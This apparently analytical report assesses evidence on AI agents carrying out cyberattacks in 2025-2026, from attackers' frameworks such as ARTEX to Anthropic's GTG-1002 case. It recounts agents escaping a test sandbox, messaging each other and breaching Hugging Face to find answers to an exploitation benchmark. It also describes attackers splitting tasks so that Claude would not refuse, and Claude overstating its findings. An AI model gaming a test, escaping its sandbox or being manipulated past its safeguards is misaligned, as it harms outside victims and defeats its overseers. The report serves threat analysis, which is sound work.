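The exploit_agent server gave Google a detailed view of a tool, but no public proof that the tool had broken into anything. In an investigated intrusion, there is a victim and usually some record of what the intruder did, but investigators can't see who or what gave the orders.

Such cases were common by the autumn of 2026. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. The attackers had used penetration-testing frameworks such as ARTEX, Cairn and PentAGI on systems they had no permission to test. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that a spokesperson would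 not say how many federal agencies the attackers had hit.

### ARTEX

A developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX for free in July 2026, for authorised testing, and attackers were using it by August. The FBI's warning of 13 November, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), lists victims in sectors including finance, government, defence, energy and healthcare. Attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another case, attackers got in through a cloud backup service run by the software company ConnectWise, which gave them a way into more than 2,250 customer accounts. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that Microsoft attributed that attack to hackers backed by the Chinese state.

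ARTEX has no language model of its own, so its agents run on an outside one. Attackers mostly chose Chinese models, especially cheap versions of DeepSeek, which had no observable safeguards against requests presented as penetration testing.

The FBI sorted the activity it observed by attack stage, and those stages cover most of Mandiant's list. AI agents worked out what stolen cloud passwords and keys would let them do, broke in through web flaws and weak passwords, installed webshells and gained administrator rights. They catalogued more than 110,000 entries in a directory of users and machines. They also tried to reach the servers that control a victim's network, but security software blocked them.

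That breakdown pools many attacks, so it doesn't show that any one of them covered every stage. The webshells may come from one victim and the directory from another. But the FBI reports that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Each of those must have included reconnaissance, a break-in and an escalation of privileges, three of Mandiant's eight stages.

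How much people do in ARTEX intrusions is less certain. The FBI says ARTEX needs "minimal human interaction" once someone has set the objective, which is close to Dana's position. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of a later FBI notice, says people still pick the targets and supervise the runs. Both can be true, since an attacker can supervise a run and rarely need to correct it. ARTEX intrusions therefore reach Level 5 if the definition allows a person to approve steps. Otherwise, the level depends on how each attacker ran the tool.

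Google knew about these intrusions when it announced the fifth level. *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), which Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) and Mandiant published on 30 October, describes "highly-automated" intrusions and advises organisations on how to defend against them. Aurora Blum and David Mainor, two of its eight authors, also worked on the November report. ARTEX may well have influenced Google's assessment more than the headlines suggest, because it had known victims. According to EconoTimes' *Suspected North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into Malware Route* (2026), GTIG said exploit_agent's settings showed what the framework was configured to do, not verified activity.

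In one ARTEX operation that Amazon investigated, the attackers stole keys to AI services and used them to cover the cost of the model that searched for more keys, Greig reports. Someone still had to start the operation, but nobody had to keep adding money to an account to keep it running.

The developer took ARTEX down on 8 October, but other people had already copied it. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet between June and late November, about 90% of them first seen after the takedown. Some belong to researchers and lawful testers, so the count is better evidence of how easy the tool is to get than of the number of attacks.

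### Cairn, PentAGI and an unfinished framework

Google's November report linked Cairn and PentAGI to attacks on an aerospace organisation in the United States and on organisations across Asia. Otto doesn't say which framework the attackers used in each case. *Agentic AI frameworks push hacking threat to ‘inflection point,’ Google warns* (Geller, 2026) connects Cairn with the aerospace campaign, and Riley connects PentAGI with the scanning in Asia.

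The attackers seem to have got into the aerospace organisation, because DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*, calls the case an intrusion. It is much less clear what Cairn's agents did there, what the attackers did themselves and what they took. Google, quoted by Geller, says attackers use such frameworks "to execute multi-stage intrusions at greater operational velocity". That would fit Level 5, but the sentence is about attackers in general, so it doesn't establish this attack's level.

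In a separate investigation, *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that attackers used Cairn to "autonomously breach" organisations in those sectors. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026), published the same day and apparently about the same campaign, says Chinese-speaking attackers gained access to, or data from, 10 of at least 19 targets.

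The success rate is therefore at most 53%. Even that may be too high, since investigators could have missed targets where the agents failed and left little trace. "Access or data" could cover anything from a minor login to a company's designs. Still, an autonomous breach presumably means that the agents both found a way in and used it, which is two stages, so the campaign probably reaches Level 5.

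Nothing published shows that the aerospace organisation Google described was one of those 19 targets. The use of Cairn doesn't link the cases, because several groups have it. In *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, Arghire (2026) counted at least three such groups by October, some of them financially motivated.

The PentAGI campaign ranks lower on present evidence, because Riley mentions no break-in after the scanning.

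Google has also watched a China-linked espionage group try to build its own framework. The group wanted an agent that would observe a target, reason about what to do next and find out which services the target's machines were running. CyberInsider reports that as of September the group was still trying to build it. In November, Otto again mentions a China-nexus group building an automated attack framework, probably for espionage. This could be the same group or another one. Espionage groups may want a framework that is harder to detect than the free ones. No attack has been reported, so there is nothing to rate on Google's scale.

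### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

The main case in Google's September report took place in the second quarter of 2026. An attacker, probably after money, got into an organisation's cloud infrastructure, the computers and storage it rents over the internet, and then used it as a base for robbing others.

The attacker combined an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for agents. The agents used playbooks, written in advance as text files, to scan other organisations' systems for flaws and steal credentials (passwords, keys and anything else that lets someone log in). If a scan failed, the agents diagnosed and fixed the problem. They also switched between internet addresses without human instruction.

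Those addresses belonged to the first victim. If the thief operates from the hotel chain's cloud account, for example, a travel agency that checks its logs sees the requests it expects from a hotel chain and has little reason to block them.

The operation yielded thousands of credentials. According to CyberInsider, GTIG thought it significant for its speed and independence, since the techniques were familiar ones.

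Accounts differ on how much of this AI did. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* says the attacker broke into the cloud infrastructure before assembling the agents. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* says agents also carried out that first break-in, then planned, built and ran the campaign, all in less than six hours. In both accounts, agents carried out at least two stages, the reconnaissance and the theft against the other organisations.

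If one of the playbooks said "when a site blocks you, change address", then a person made that decision in advance, much as WannaCry's makers did. The agents' own contribution was clearest when they met a problem the playbooks hadn't covered. Google's description of errors resolved in real time suggests that this happened but doesn't show how often.

This campaign reaches Level 5 by the definition that Mancini reports, but it had taken place by the end of June, more than four months before Google announced that level. Either Google's full definition requires more than the reported wording, or attackers had reached Level 5 before Google's announcement.

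Google's September statement that it had seen no fully autonomous pipelines doesn't rule out the second possibility. In CyberInsider's fuller version, the statement covers only pipelines that find and exploit zero-days from start to finish, so it is consistent with agents collecting passwords entirely on their own using familiar techniques.

The same September report describes a system holding more than 23,800 stolen secrets, which was discovered separately from the six-hour campaign. Mandiant traced the campaign by investigating an intrusion, while GTIG found the secrets on an exposed command-and-control server, a machine that attackers use to direct their operations. The server ran a reconnaissance platform called Recon, with files of instructions, knowledge and memory for agents. Recon later became a dashboard for organising the secrets and checking which still worked. No reported evidence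 connects the two cases.

The dashboard doesn't show how its owner got the secrets. Agents may have harvested all 23,800, or the owner may have bought most of them from other criminals and used agents only to sort them.

### Attacks that go through an AI tool

Some attacks use AI heavily and still rank low on the scale. Google's November report describes intrusions at cryptocurrency firms in North America and Europe by a suspected North Korean group it calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE. Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* (2026) lists UNC1069 and MASAN as other names for the group.

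The attackers posed as recruiters and invited employees to video calls on fake meeting sites. The recruiters' photographs carried SynthID, an invisible watermark for AI-generated images, according to CoinLab's *Google reports AI-tool tampering in attacks on crypto firms* (2026). When the call appeared to fail, the site offered a supposed repair, and employees who ran it let the attackers in. GTIG thought language models had probably written some of the scripts behind this step.

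Once inside, the attackers changed the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, in the firms' shared code. After that, any developer who started the tool there also downloaded a backdoor. To blend in, the attackers labelled some of their access tokens "Microsoft Copilot", the name of another AI product. CoinLab notes that the public account doesn't name the firms or establish whether the group stole money from them.

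The attackers used AI to make the photographs and probably to write some scripts, and they abused the victims' own AI software, Claude Code. None of this put AI in charge of an attack stage. Claude Code can run commands automatically at set moments, such as when someone opens it, and the attackers added their own command. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* that this didn't require a flaw in the tool. The language model had nothing to decide, and the same trick would work with any program that runs commands from a shared settings file, whether or not it contains AI.

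The level would be harder to judge if the attackers had hidden written instructions in the firms' code and the *model* had followed them. The victim's own agent might then have searched for passwords and chosen which to send out, and AI would have carried out part of the attack.

Some intruders steal access to AI services. SecurityBrief US describes one who entered a victim's cloud account with an exposed access token, switched on its AI services and requested more graphics hardware to run AI workloads at the victim's expense. Cornelißen cites a similar case in which more than 500,000 requests went through in under eight hours, or over 17 a second. Those figures show that the stolen service was heavily used, but a person could have carried out the theft entirely by hand.

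### The levels these cases support

None of the press or government accounts gives Google's own rating for any of these campaigns, so every level in the table is inferred from the wording that Mancini reports. A blank means that the evidence is too thin or that there is no attack to grade. Levels 1 to 4 have no published definitions, so any grade lower than 5 can only be given as "below 5".

| Campaign | Stages done by AI | Human role | Level |
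|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEX intrusions | At least three in the fastest cases, from reconnaissance to privileged access | Set the objective; may have supervised | Inferred: 5 if a person may approve steps, otherwise unclear |
| Cairn, US aerospace organisation | Unclear | Unclear | |
| Cairn, Unit 42's investigation | The break-in, and presumably reconnaissance | Presumably chose the targets | Inferred: probably 5 |
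| PentAGI, organisations in Asia | Reconnaissance | Customised the framework | Inferred: below 5 |
| China-nexus group's own framework | None reported | Building the framework | |
| Six-hour credential theft | Reconnaissance and theft; possibly the first break-in | Supplied the prompt and instructions; possibly broke in first | Inferred: 5 if a person may approve steps, otherwise probably 5 |
| Recon server with 23,800 secrets | Unclear | Unclear | |
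| MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, cryptocurrency firms | None; AI made photographs and probably scripts | Deceived employees and changed the settings | Inferred: below 5 |

### How investigators recognise an AI agent

Most of these inferences depend on investigators having correctly recognised an AI agent from what it left behind. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a notice of 5 December, lists the typical signs as fast decisions, rapid changes to requests that have failed, and the use of newly discovered credentials. ("Super intelligence" here just means AI, including the cheap models that most ARTEX users choose.)

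Suppose the hotel chain's booking site rejects a request because a date is in the wrong format, and four seconds later the same visitor resends it with the date corrected. Few people could read the error and correct the request that quickly. An ordinary script could, but only if its author had foreseen that error. A dozen such corrections, each of a different and unusual error, would be good evidence that a language model was sending the requests.

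Speed alone is much weaker evidence. The FBI's breakdown of ARTEX activity includes more than 500 requests guessing the names of folders on a website, which simple scanners have done for decades. Using newly discovered credentials doesn't require AI either. In 2017 the NotPetya worm collected passwords from the machines it infected and used them to spread to others. Even together, speed and the use of newly stolen passwords aren't enough to identify an AI agent.

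Some tools include their names in their traffic, as ARTEX sometimes does, but even a genuine label identifies only the tool. The FBI warns that attackers may change such labels or add reassuring words like "authorized". Someone with an ordinary scanner could also add the ARTEX name to mislead investigators.

Leftover instructions in plain English are better evidence, because an ordinary script doesn't need them. The six-hour campaign is comparatively well documented, probably because the attacker ran the agents inside the victim's cloud, where Mandiant could examine them. More often the framework runs on the attacker's machine, and the victim sees only the requests that arrive. Even when investigators find an instruction file for agents, it may belong to an employee, because many companies' developers now use AI coding tools.

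Showing that nobody was giving orders is harder still. A three-hour intrusion leaves time for human approval. If Felix approves 20 steps and takes a minute over each, he uses only 20 of the 180 minutes. He might also type "forget the booking site, try the backups". An investigator who then saw the agents change target in the hotel's logs could easily mistake this for the AI's own decision.

The number of simultaneous attacks can be stronger evidence of autonomy than the speed of any one of them. If agents are inside 40 networks and make a decision in each one every ten seconds, they make four decisions a second, which is too many for a person to approve. But an investigator working for one victim sees only one of those networks, while the company that runs the model may see the requests for all of them.

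## Evidence from AI companies' own records: whether an earlier attack already reached level 5

A company that runs an AI model can look up much of what an investigator has to guess. Suppose Felix's agents use a model hosted by an AI company. The company's records contain his first instruction, every command the agents chose and every result. If he later types "forget the booking site, try the backups", the company has that message and the time he sent it.

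Even with these records, the company has to work out which messages to the model came from a person. A framework writes most of them, and a person's one-word approval can look much like a message from the software.

As with Gemini, the records don't include local models, other companies' models, or anything a thief does by hand. exploit_agent also used local models, so no AI company is likely to have a full record of what it did.

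### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The best-known case in AI companies' own records predates Google's announcement by more than a year. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

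An operator first entered a target. The group's framework then gave Claude agents small tasks that each looked harmless on their own, and the operators claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences. The agents mapped the targets' systems, found flaws, wrote exploits, collected passwords, moved through the networks and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value.

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It based this on the speed, number and pattern of the requests, but didn't say what unit it used to measure the work. Two examples in the report allow a rough check. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and breaking in, while the operator spent two to ten minutes on review and approval. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours on a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. The operator's share of the time was between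 about 1% and 14% in both examples.

But people made the most important decisions in those few minutes. They approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and the choice of what to take. In a shorter post about the same campaign, Anthropic estimated "perhaps 4-6" critical decisions per hacking campaign.

The operators also had to check Claude's work, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It also makes the records harder to interpret, since an agent may report a break-in that didn't happen.

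Outsiders could check very little of this. The report names no victims and gives no technical indicators, such as the internet addresses the attackers used, which would let other organisations search their own logs. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised that omission when the report came out. A day after publishing its post, Anthropic also corrected its claim that the AI made thousands of requests per second. The AI had made thousands in total, often several per second.

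Anthropic published more detail in June 2026. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reported that the AI broke in through a flaw in a public web server and used stolen keys to move through the victim's cloud systems. The AI then packaged tens of thousands of internal records, but a person directed the final download. The added detail makes the account easier to assess, though it still comes from Anthropic. MITRE's catalogue entry on the campaign closely follows Anthropic's description and adds no independent evidence.

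### Does GTG-1002 reach Level 5?

GTG-1002 is a real case that closely resembles the hypothetical Felix. Claude did at least part of the work in all eight stages on Mandiant's list, and people paused it at a few points to decide whether it should continue. If Level 5 allows a person to approve steps, attackers reached it in September 2025, fourteen months before Google's announcement.

The GTG-1002 campaign falls short of level 5 if that level requires that nobody steer the attack between its start and the theft. Anthropic contrasts the campaign with an earlier case in which people were "very much in the loop", but GTG-1002's operators were also in the loop, because they had to approve steps.

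On an intermediate reading, Level 5 requires only an unsupervised run of several stages, as in Ines's attack. GTG-1002 would qualify under that reading. In Anthropic's first example, the operator approved the exploit, and Claude then broke in, established a foothold and explored the internal network without further approval. Those actions cover three of Mandiant's stages in a row.

It is less clear who divided the work into tasks. The full report says the framework did, with Claude as its coordinator, while Anthropic's shorter post and MITRE's entry say the attackers did. Both can be true, since the attackers built the framework. But if the attackers divided the work by hand for each new target, they directed the operation more than the figure of four to six decisions suggests.

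### The 832 banned accounts

GTG-1002 was unusual even among the attackers Anthropic caught. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, leaving out banned accounts that lacked enough detail to analyse. They summarised what each account had done, identified the attack techniques and matched them to the MITRE catalogue.

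Most of the accounts used Claude for preparation, including 574 (69%) that used it to develop tools, mostly malicious software. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move through a victim's network. Four late-stage activities (gaining higher privileges, moving through the network, taking data out and doing damage) together made up 8.7% of all the activity the researchers recorded.

They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, and the share with a medium score or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The score also doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. It adds up points for the attacker, the model's contribution and the impact, so an account can score well above zero with no known victim. Guru and colleagues added the points instead of multiplying them so that they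 would notice someone who had built working malicious software before anyone used it.

None of these figures measures how often AI carried out several stages by itself. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques, but an attacker could reach that number by asking for 16 scripts and running each one by hand. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts, but got the maximum score of 100 because its framework let the AI choose and carry out one step after another. The study doesn't count how many other accounts worked this way.

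Banned accounts aren't a representative sample of attackers either, because they include only attackers who used Claude, got caught and left enough detail behind. The 6.5% figure could be too low, because attackers may switch to a local model for the stages that a hosted model would refuse to help with. It could also be too high, because accounts with a lot of detail probably belonged to the busiest attackers.

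The study ended in March 2026, and the situation may have changed since then. In September, Anthropic was already warning that state-level hacking campaigns no longer required a large team (Riley, 2026, *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*).

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without being told to. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in a sandbox that was supposed to keep them off the internet.

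The tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. The agents rarely gave up, and instead looked for the answers elsewhere. They left each other messages in an internal service that supplied them with software, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the unsolved 198. They then used previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet.

The agents targeted Hugging Face as a likely place to find the answers. One agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's live systems, gained administrator-level access and copied four private code repositories. They went from a single compromised machine to controlling parts of several clusters (groups of connected computers) in less than 13 hours. An unreleased research model did most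 of the work, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some of it.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company assumed it had an attacker and reported the break-in to the police. It didn't know which model was behind the attack, or even whether an AI company was running it. In a later timeline, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the agents' logs. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But only OpenAI's records could show that the agents' assigned goal was to solve a test.

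OpenAI had those records but was slow to connect them to the breach at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed agents using the message board and getting online about a month before a security alert on 27 June. Staff who investigated the alert decided the test could continue. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether its own data was safe. It found evidence of its agents' involvement three days later, after another alert. Even a provider's nearly complete records can fail to help the victim in time, because staff have to read them first.

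*Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* (Geller, 2026) links the Google incidents to the same defects in a testing environment that had affected OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

### Can the scale grade an attack that nobody ordered?

The Hugging Face breach goes further than GTG-1002 if judged only by which stages of the attack AI carried out and how much humans steered it. The agents carried out every stage on Mandiant's list, from studying the target to taking the data, and nobody approved the steps. But Level 5, as Mancini paraphrases it, involves at least one human operator.

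OpenAI's staff set the tasks and started the agents, so in a loose sense they were operators. But nobody at OpenAI named Hugging Face as a target, whereas Dana named the hotel chain and wanted its records. If an operator is someone who sets up an *attack*, the breach had no operator and doesn't fit the definition of Level 5, although it was more autonomous than most of the attacks that do.

An agent's goal makes little difference to the people defending a network, because stolen credentials work equally well for getting test answers or guest records. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, by the SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer-supported security monitoring service, argues that the breach was new in the speed and autonomy of the operator, "human or model", but not in the techniques used.

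It matters more to anyone who uses the scale to track what hackers are doing. The agents had an unreleased model, reduced safeguards and a lot of computing time, and few criminals have all three. The breach is therefore strong evidence of what AI agents can do, but it is only weak evidence of how hackers were using them in July 2026. OpenAI treats criminal use of such groups of agents as a threat in the near future.

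The two kinds of case also call for different responses, since the police can look for Dana, while a company can shut down its own test. Someone can still be responsible when there is no attacker. Mancini reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the incident and accused it of disregarding public safety.

The scale could still cover such breaches if Google dropped the human operator from the definition and recorded separately whether anyone had ordered the attack. The Hugging Face breach would then be rated Level 5, with a note that nobody ordered it. Without the note, a laboratory accident could inflate the reported threat from hackers.

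### What "first" can mean

Three companies have claimed a first, each with different qualifications.

| Case | What the company claimed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, September 2025 | Anthropic: the first documented large-scale cyberattack without substantial human intervention | Chose the targets and approved a few major steps |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI: the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation | Set the test tasks and started the agents |
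| exploit_agent, announced in November 2026 | Google: the first time it had found hackers fully automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws | Set up the framework |

The claims contradict each other only when they are shortened. If "first" means the first attack in which AI carried out several stages, the attack Google describes wasn't the first, because GTG-1002 had done that more than a year earlier.

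Google's claim is no stronger if "first" means the first intrusion that no person directed. The Hugging Face breach came four months before the announcement, and Google's own models had broken into three companies by September. Google must have known about the Hugging Face breach when it said in September that it had seen no fully autonomous attacks, so it was presumably excluding accidents by AI companies.

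Google's claim is stronger if it covers only attacks ordered by hackers. That excludes the Hugging Face breach, which no hacker ordered. GTG-1002 is also excluded, because its operators approved steps. The closest rival case is the six-hour credential theft from the second quarter of 2026, whose agents may also have worked without approval. But no one has reported that those agents turned new fixes into exploits, as exploit_agent was built to do. Google's claim therefore holds if it is limited to that work, up to the break-in. The credential theft may well have come first for the later stages of an attack.

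The safest reading is still Vanderlee's, that Google had not identified such a system before. Few outsiders could disprove that, but it is weaker evidence of what attackers had already done. GTG-1002 worked through Claude, so Anthropic, not Google, has the records of its instructions. If Google raises the level only for attacks it has seen itself, attackers may have reached Level 5 before the date Google gives for it.

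## Evidence from counts, repeated reports and tests: whether there was an inflection point

Google announced that the threat as a whole had reached a "critical inflection point" with the arrival of the fifth level, as attackers went from typing requests to a model to running multi-agent frameworks that carry out several stages of an attack. The coverage doesn't tie the phrase to any particular number.

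In mathematics, an inflection point is where a curve changes the direction in which it bends. Suppose AI agents break into 10, 18, 24 and 28 networks in four successive months. The count rises by less each month (8, then 6, then 4). If the next three counts are 33, 41 and 52, the increases are growing again (5, then 8, then 11), and the inflection point lies around the fourth month. An analyst could not have identified it that month, because doing so requires counts of the same quantity, made the same way, for several months on both sides.

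In ordinary speech, an "inflection point" is a turning point after which things are different in kind. One well-documented attack could support that claim without data on a trend, provided that attackers had done nothing like it before and that the difference matters. Google probably meant something like this, since the title of its report describes activity crossing a "threshold". But its analysts also emphasise speed and scale, which are quantities, so measurements over time are relevant as well as individual cases.

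### Five reports in a year

The AI Threat Tracker is useful here because the same unit examined the same subject five times between November 2025 and November 2026.

In the first of these, Google said that besides using AI to work faster, attackers had begun to use new malware that called on AI during live operations and could change its behaviour while running. Google called this "a new operational phase of AI abuse". Joyce, vice-president of Google Threat Intelligence, also wrote of "a new phase" but described the attackers as still experimenting.

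In its February edition, Google (2026) reported productivity gains in researching targets, deceiving people and writing malicious software, and described what it had found as "early indicators" and proofs of concept. By May, it was describing a move by attackers to the "industrial-scale application" of AI. The main new case was a zero-day exploit, which SiliconANGLE (2026) called the first that criminals were confirmed to have developed with AI. It got around two-factor authentication (a second check after the password, such as a code from a phone) in a popular administration tool. The criminals planned to use it on many victims at once, but their mistakes probably interfered with the plan.

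In September, Google said the change since May was how little human involvement remained, SiliconANGLE reported. Google had still not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets, and it announced the inflection point ten weeks later.

Four of the five editions announced a new phase, a new scale or a new degree of autonomy. These can't all be upward bends in one curve unless growth slowed between them. Fast but fairly steady growth would fit the five editions at least as well. If each announcement marked a change in kind, November 2026 was one of several such changes, and Google would have to explain why this one was critical.

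AI did a larger share of the work in each successive case. It first supplied commands to malicious software, then helped write an exploit, then ran the six-hour credential theft, and then turned fixes into attacks in exploit_agent. However, each edition features the most striking cases GTIG has found, and the most striking case out of 500 will usually be more extreme than the most striking out of 50. If GTIG examined more AI-related attacks each quarter, AI's share of the work could grow in the featured cases while staying much the same in the typical attack.

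### Did the attackers change, or what Google saw?

Google's September and November statements don't by themselves show a change between those months, though they look like a before and an after. The fuller version of the September statement covered only pipelines that find and exploit zero-days from start to finish. exploit_agent works from published fixes, so it uses n-days. GTIG could have made the same statement in September even if it had found the server in August.

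Luck also partly determined when the framework was found, and it could have been running for some time by then. The word "pilot" in its settings suggests that it was fairly new, but doesn't show when it started.

Google's definitions add to the uncertainty. If the September edition didn't use the five levels, the level the threat rose from is unknown. Google could settle this by grading its older cases. The six-hour credential theft would probably be graded level 5, which would move the date the threshold was crossed back to the second quarter of 2026.

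The better evidence that attackers changed comes from outside Google. ARTEX, the free framework behind many of the intrusions that the FBI described, came out in July 2026, and attackers were using it within weeks. ThreatRoundup reported 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, about 90% of them first seen after 8 October. That works out at roughly 60 to 85 new panels a week between the July release and that date, and about 1,000 a week afterwards. These figures count panels, not attacks, and some of the increase may be due to researchers, who had more reason to search for panels once ARTEX was notorious. But better searching is unlikely to explain a rise of more than tenfold.

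AI appeared in just 8% of the incidents that the security company Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026, according to *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026). But Hultquist told reporters in September that he now assumed every attacker was using AI in some way. Both could be right, because a victim's machines rarely show whether a chatbot corrected the phishing message. The 8% therefore probably understates AI use, though it probably overstates *autonomous* attacks, since an incident in which a person used one AI-written script could also count. The figure also covers a period when attackers had only just started using ARTEX.

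### Twenty-two zero-days in August

A count of exploited zero-days comes closest to supporting an inflection point. Markovic reports that attackers exploited 22 zero-days in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. The count comes from Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which GTIG published on 30 September.

*The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) gives an average of 11 zero-days a month for 2026. The data run to August, so the average seems to include that month. Eight months at 11 make about 88 zero-days, and subtracting August's 22 leaves about 66 for the other seven months, or about 9.4 a month.

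Could 22 be a fluke? The usual way to check is a Poisson model, which gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently at a steady average rate. With an average of 11 a month, the probability of 22 or more is

P(X ≥ 22) = Σ e⁻¹¹ · 11ᵏ / k!, summed over k = 22, 23, 24, … ≈ 0.0023

That probability is about 0.2%, or one month in 440. If the underlying rate was 9.4, it falls to about 0.03%, or one month in 3,000. On this model, chance is a poor explanation for the August count.

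But this calculation applies to a month picked in advance, and August probably gets attention because its count was so high. At a steady rate of 11 a month, the probability that at least one of the eight months reaches 22 is 1 − (1 − 0.0023)⁸, or about 1.8%.

The model also assumes, doubtfully, that each zero-day arrives independently of the others. Attackers often combine several flaws in one attack, and someone who finds one mistake in a product may find the same mistake elsewhere in it. If zero-days always came in pairs, August would have had 11 pairs against an average of 5.5. The probability of 11 or more pairs in a given month is about 2.5%, and the probability of at least one such month in eight is about 18%. These figures are only illustrative, because real zero-days don't arrive in neat pairs, but they show how much the original 0.2% depends on the unchecked assumption of independence.

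GTIG counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in March. The 2023 total works out to 8.3 a month, before attackers had agents like these. The first seven months of 2026 averaged only slightly more, at 9.4 a month, so the case for an inflection point in zero-days depends heavily on August. Google published its report in November, but Markovic's article on it gives no count later than August's, although September and October were over by then.

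In its review of 2025, Google warned that its counts may also change as investigators discover past incidents, and that it can't confirm every outside report it relies on.

Even a lasting rise in the counts wouldn't show that AI caused it. In August, for example, the security company Check Point reported that Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea, had used a Windows zero-day against defence organisations after approaching people with fake job offers. The summary by CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, doesn't mention AI in that campaign. AI clearly played a part in the exploit from May, but the counts might not include it. GTIG counts a flaw as a zero-day only if attackers exploited it before a fix was public, and the criminals' mistakes may have prevented them from doing so.

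exploit_agent wouldn't appear in the counts either. If it had broken into every French website on its operator's list in August by working from published fixes, the number of zero-days would still have been 22.

### Known flaws rose faster

GTIG itself didn't read its data as a surge in zero-days. The rise came from attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into attacks "rather than a flood of new zero-days", it wrote in a passage that Greig (2026) quotes in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*. Converting GTIG's totals to monthly averages gives:

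| Flaws that attackers exploited | Per month, 2025 | Per month, January to August 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6 | 17.6 | 1.7 times |
| Zero-days | 7.5 | About 11 | 1.5 times |
| N-days (all minus zero-days) | 3.1 | About 6.6 | 2.1 times |
| Flaws that GTIG rates High Risk | 2.3 | 9.4 | 4 times |

The n-day row is approximate because it assumes that the totals for all exploited flaws include every zero-day. On that assumption, n-days grew faster than zero-days but added about the same number of flaws each month.

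The fourfold rise in high-risk flaws is the strongest figure for Google's case. GTIG uses its own risk ratings, and Vanderlee told Greig that attackers can usually exploit a high-risk flaw reliably and on a wide scale. Someone with a framework like exploit_agent would want such flaws. But the table compares just two periods, so it shows an increase but can't show whether or when there was an inflection point. As for the cause, GTIG said only that it was "possible" that attackers found AI more useful for n-days than for discovering zero-days.

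Another possible cause is that attackers had more flaws to choose from. Software makers and researchers disclosed 5,045 flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed during the year. If they had kept exploiting the same share of a growing supply, the number of exploited flaws would have risen without any change in how they worked. This could account for much of the increase in the first row of the table, but hardly for a fourfold rise in high-risk flaws.

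An inflection point is also easiest to see in disclosures. *Don't swing at everything* (2026), from Cisco's security research team Talos, reported that disclosures had grown 49% from the previous year and were close to 200 a day by the end of June. It called this "still not the hockey-stick moment". GTIG's August figure works out at about 346 a day, so a sharp rise may have come over the summer. If AI caused it, though, much of the rise came from defenders using AI to find flaws and get them fixed.

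Attackers can exploit flaws that defenders find with AI. Hacktron, an AI research agent, found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and the flaw became public in early 2026. GTIG saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of disclosure and five more groups within seven. Nobody has reported that the attackers used AI to exploit it.

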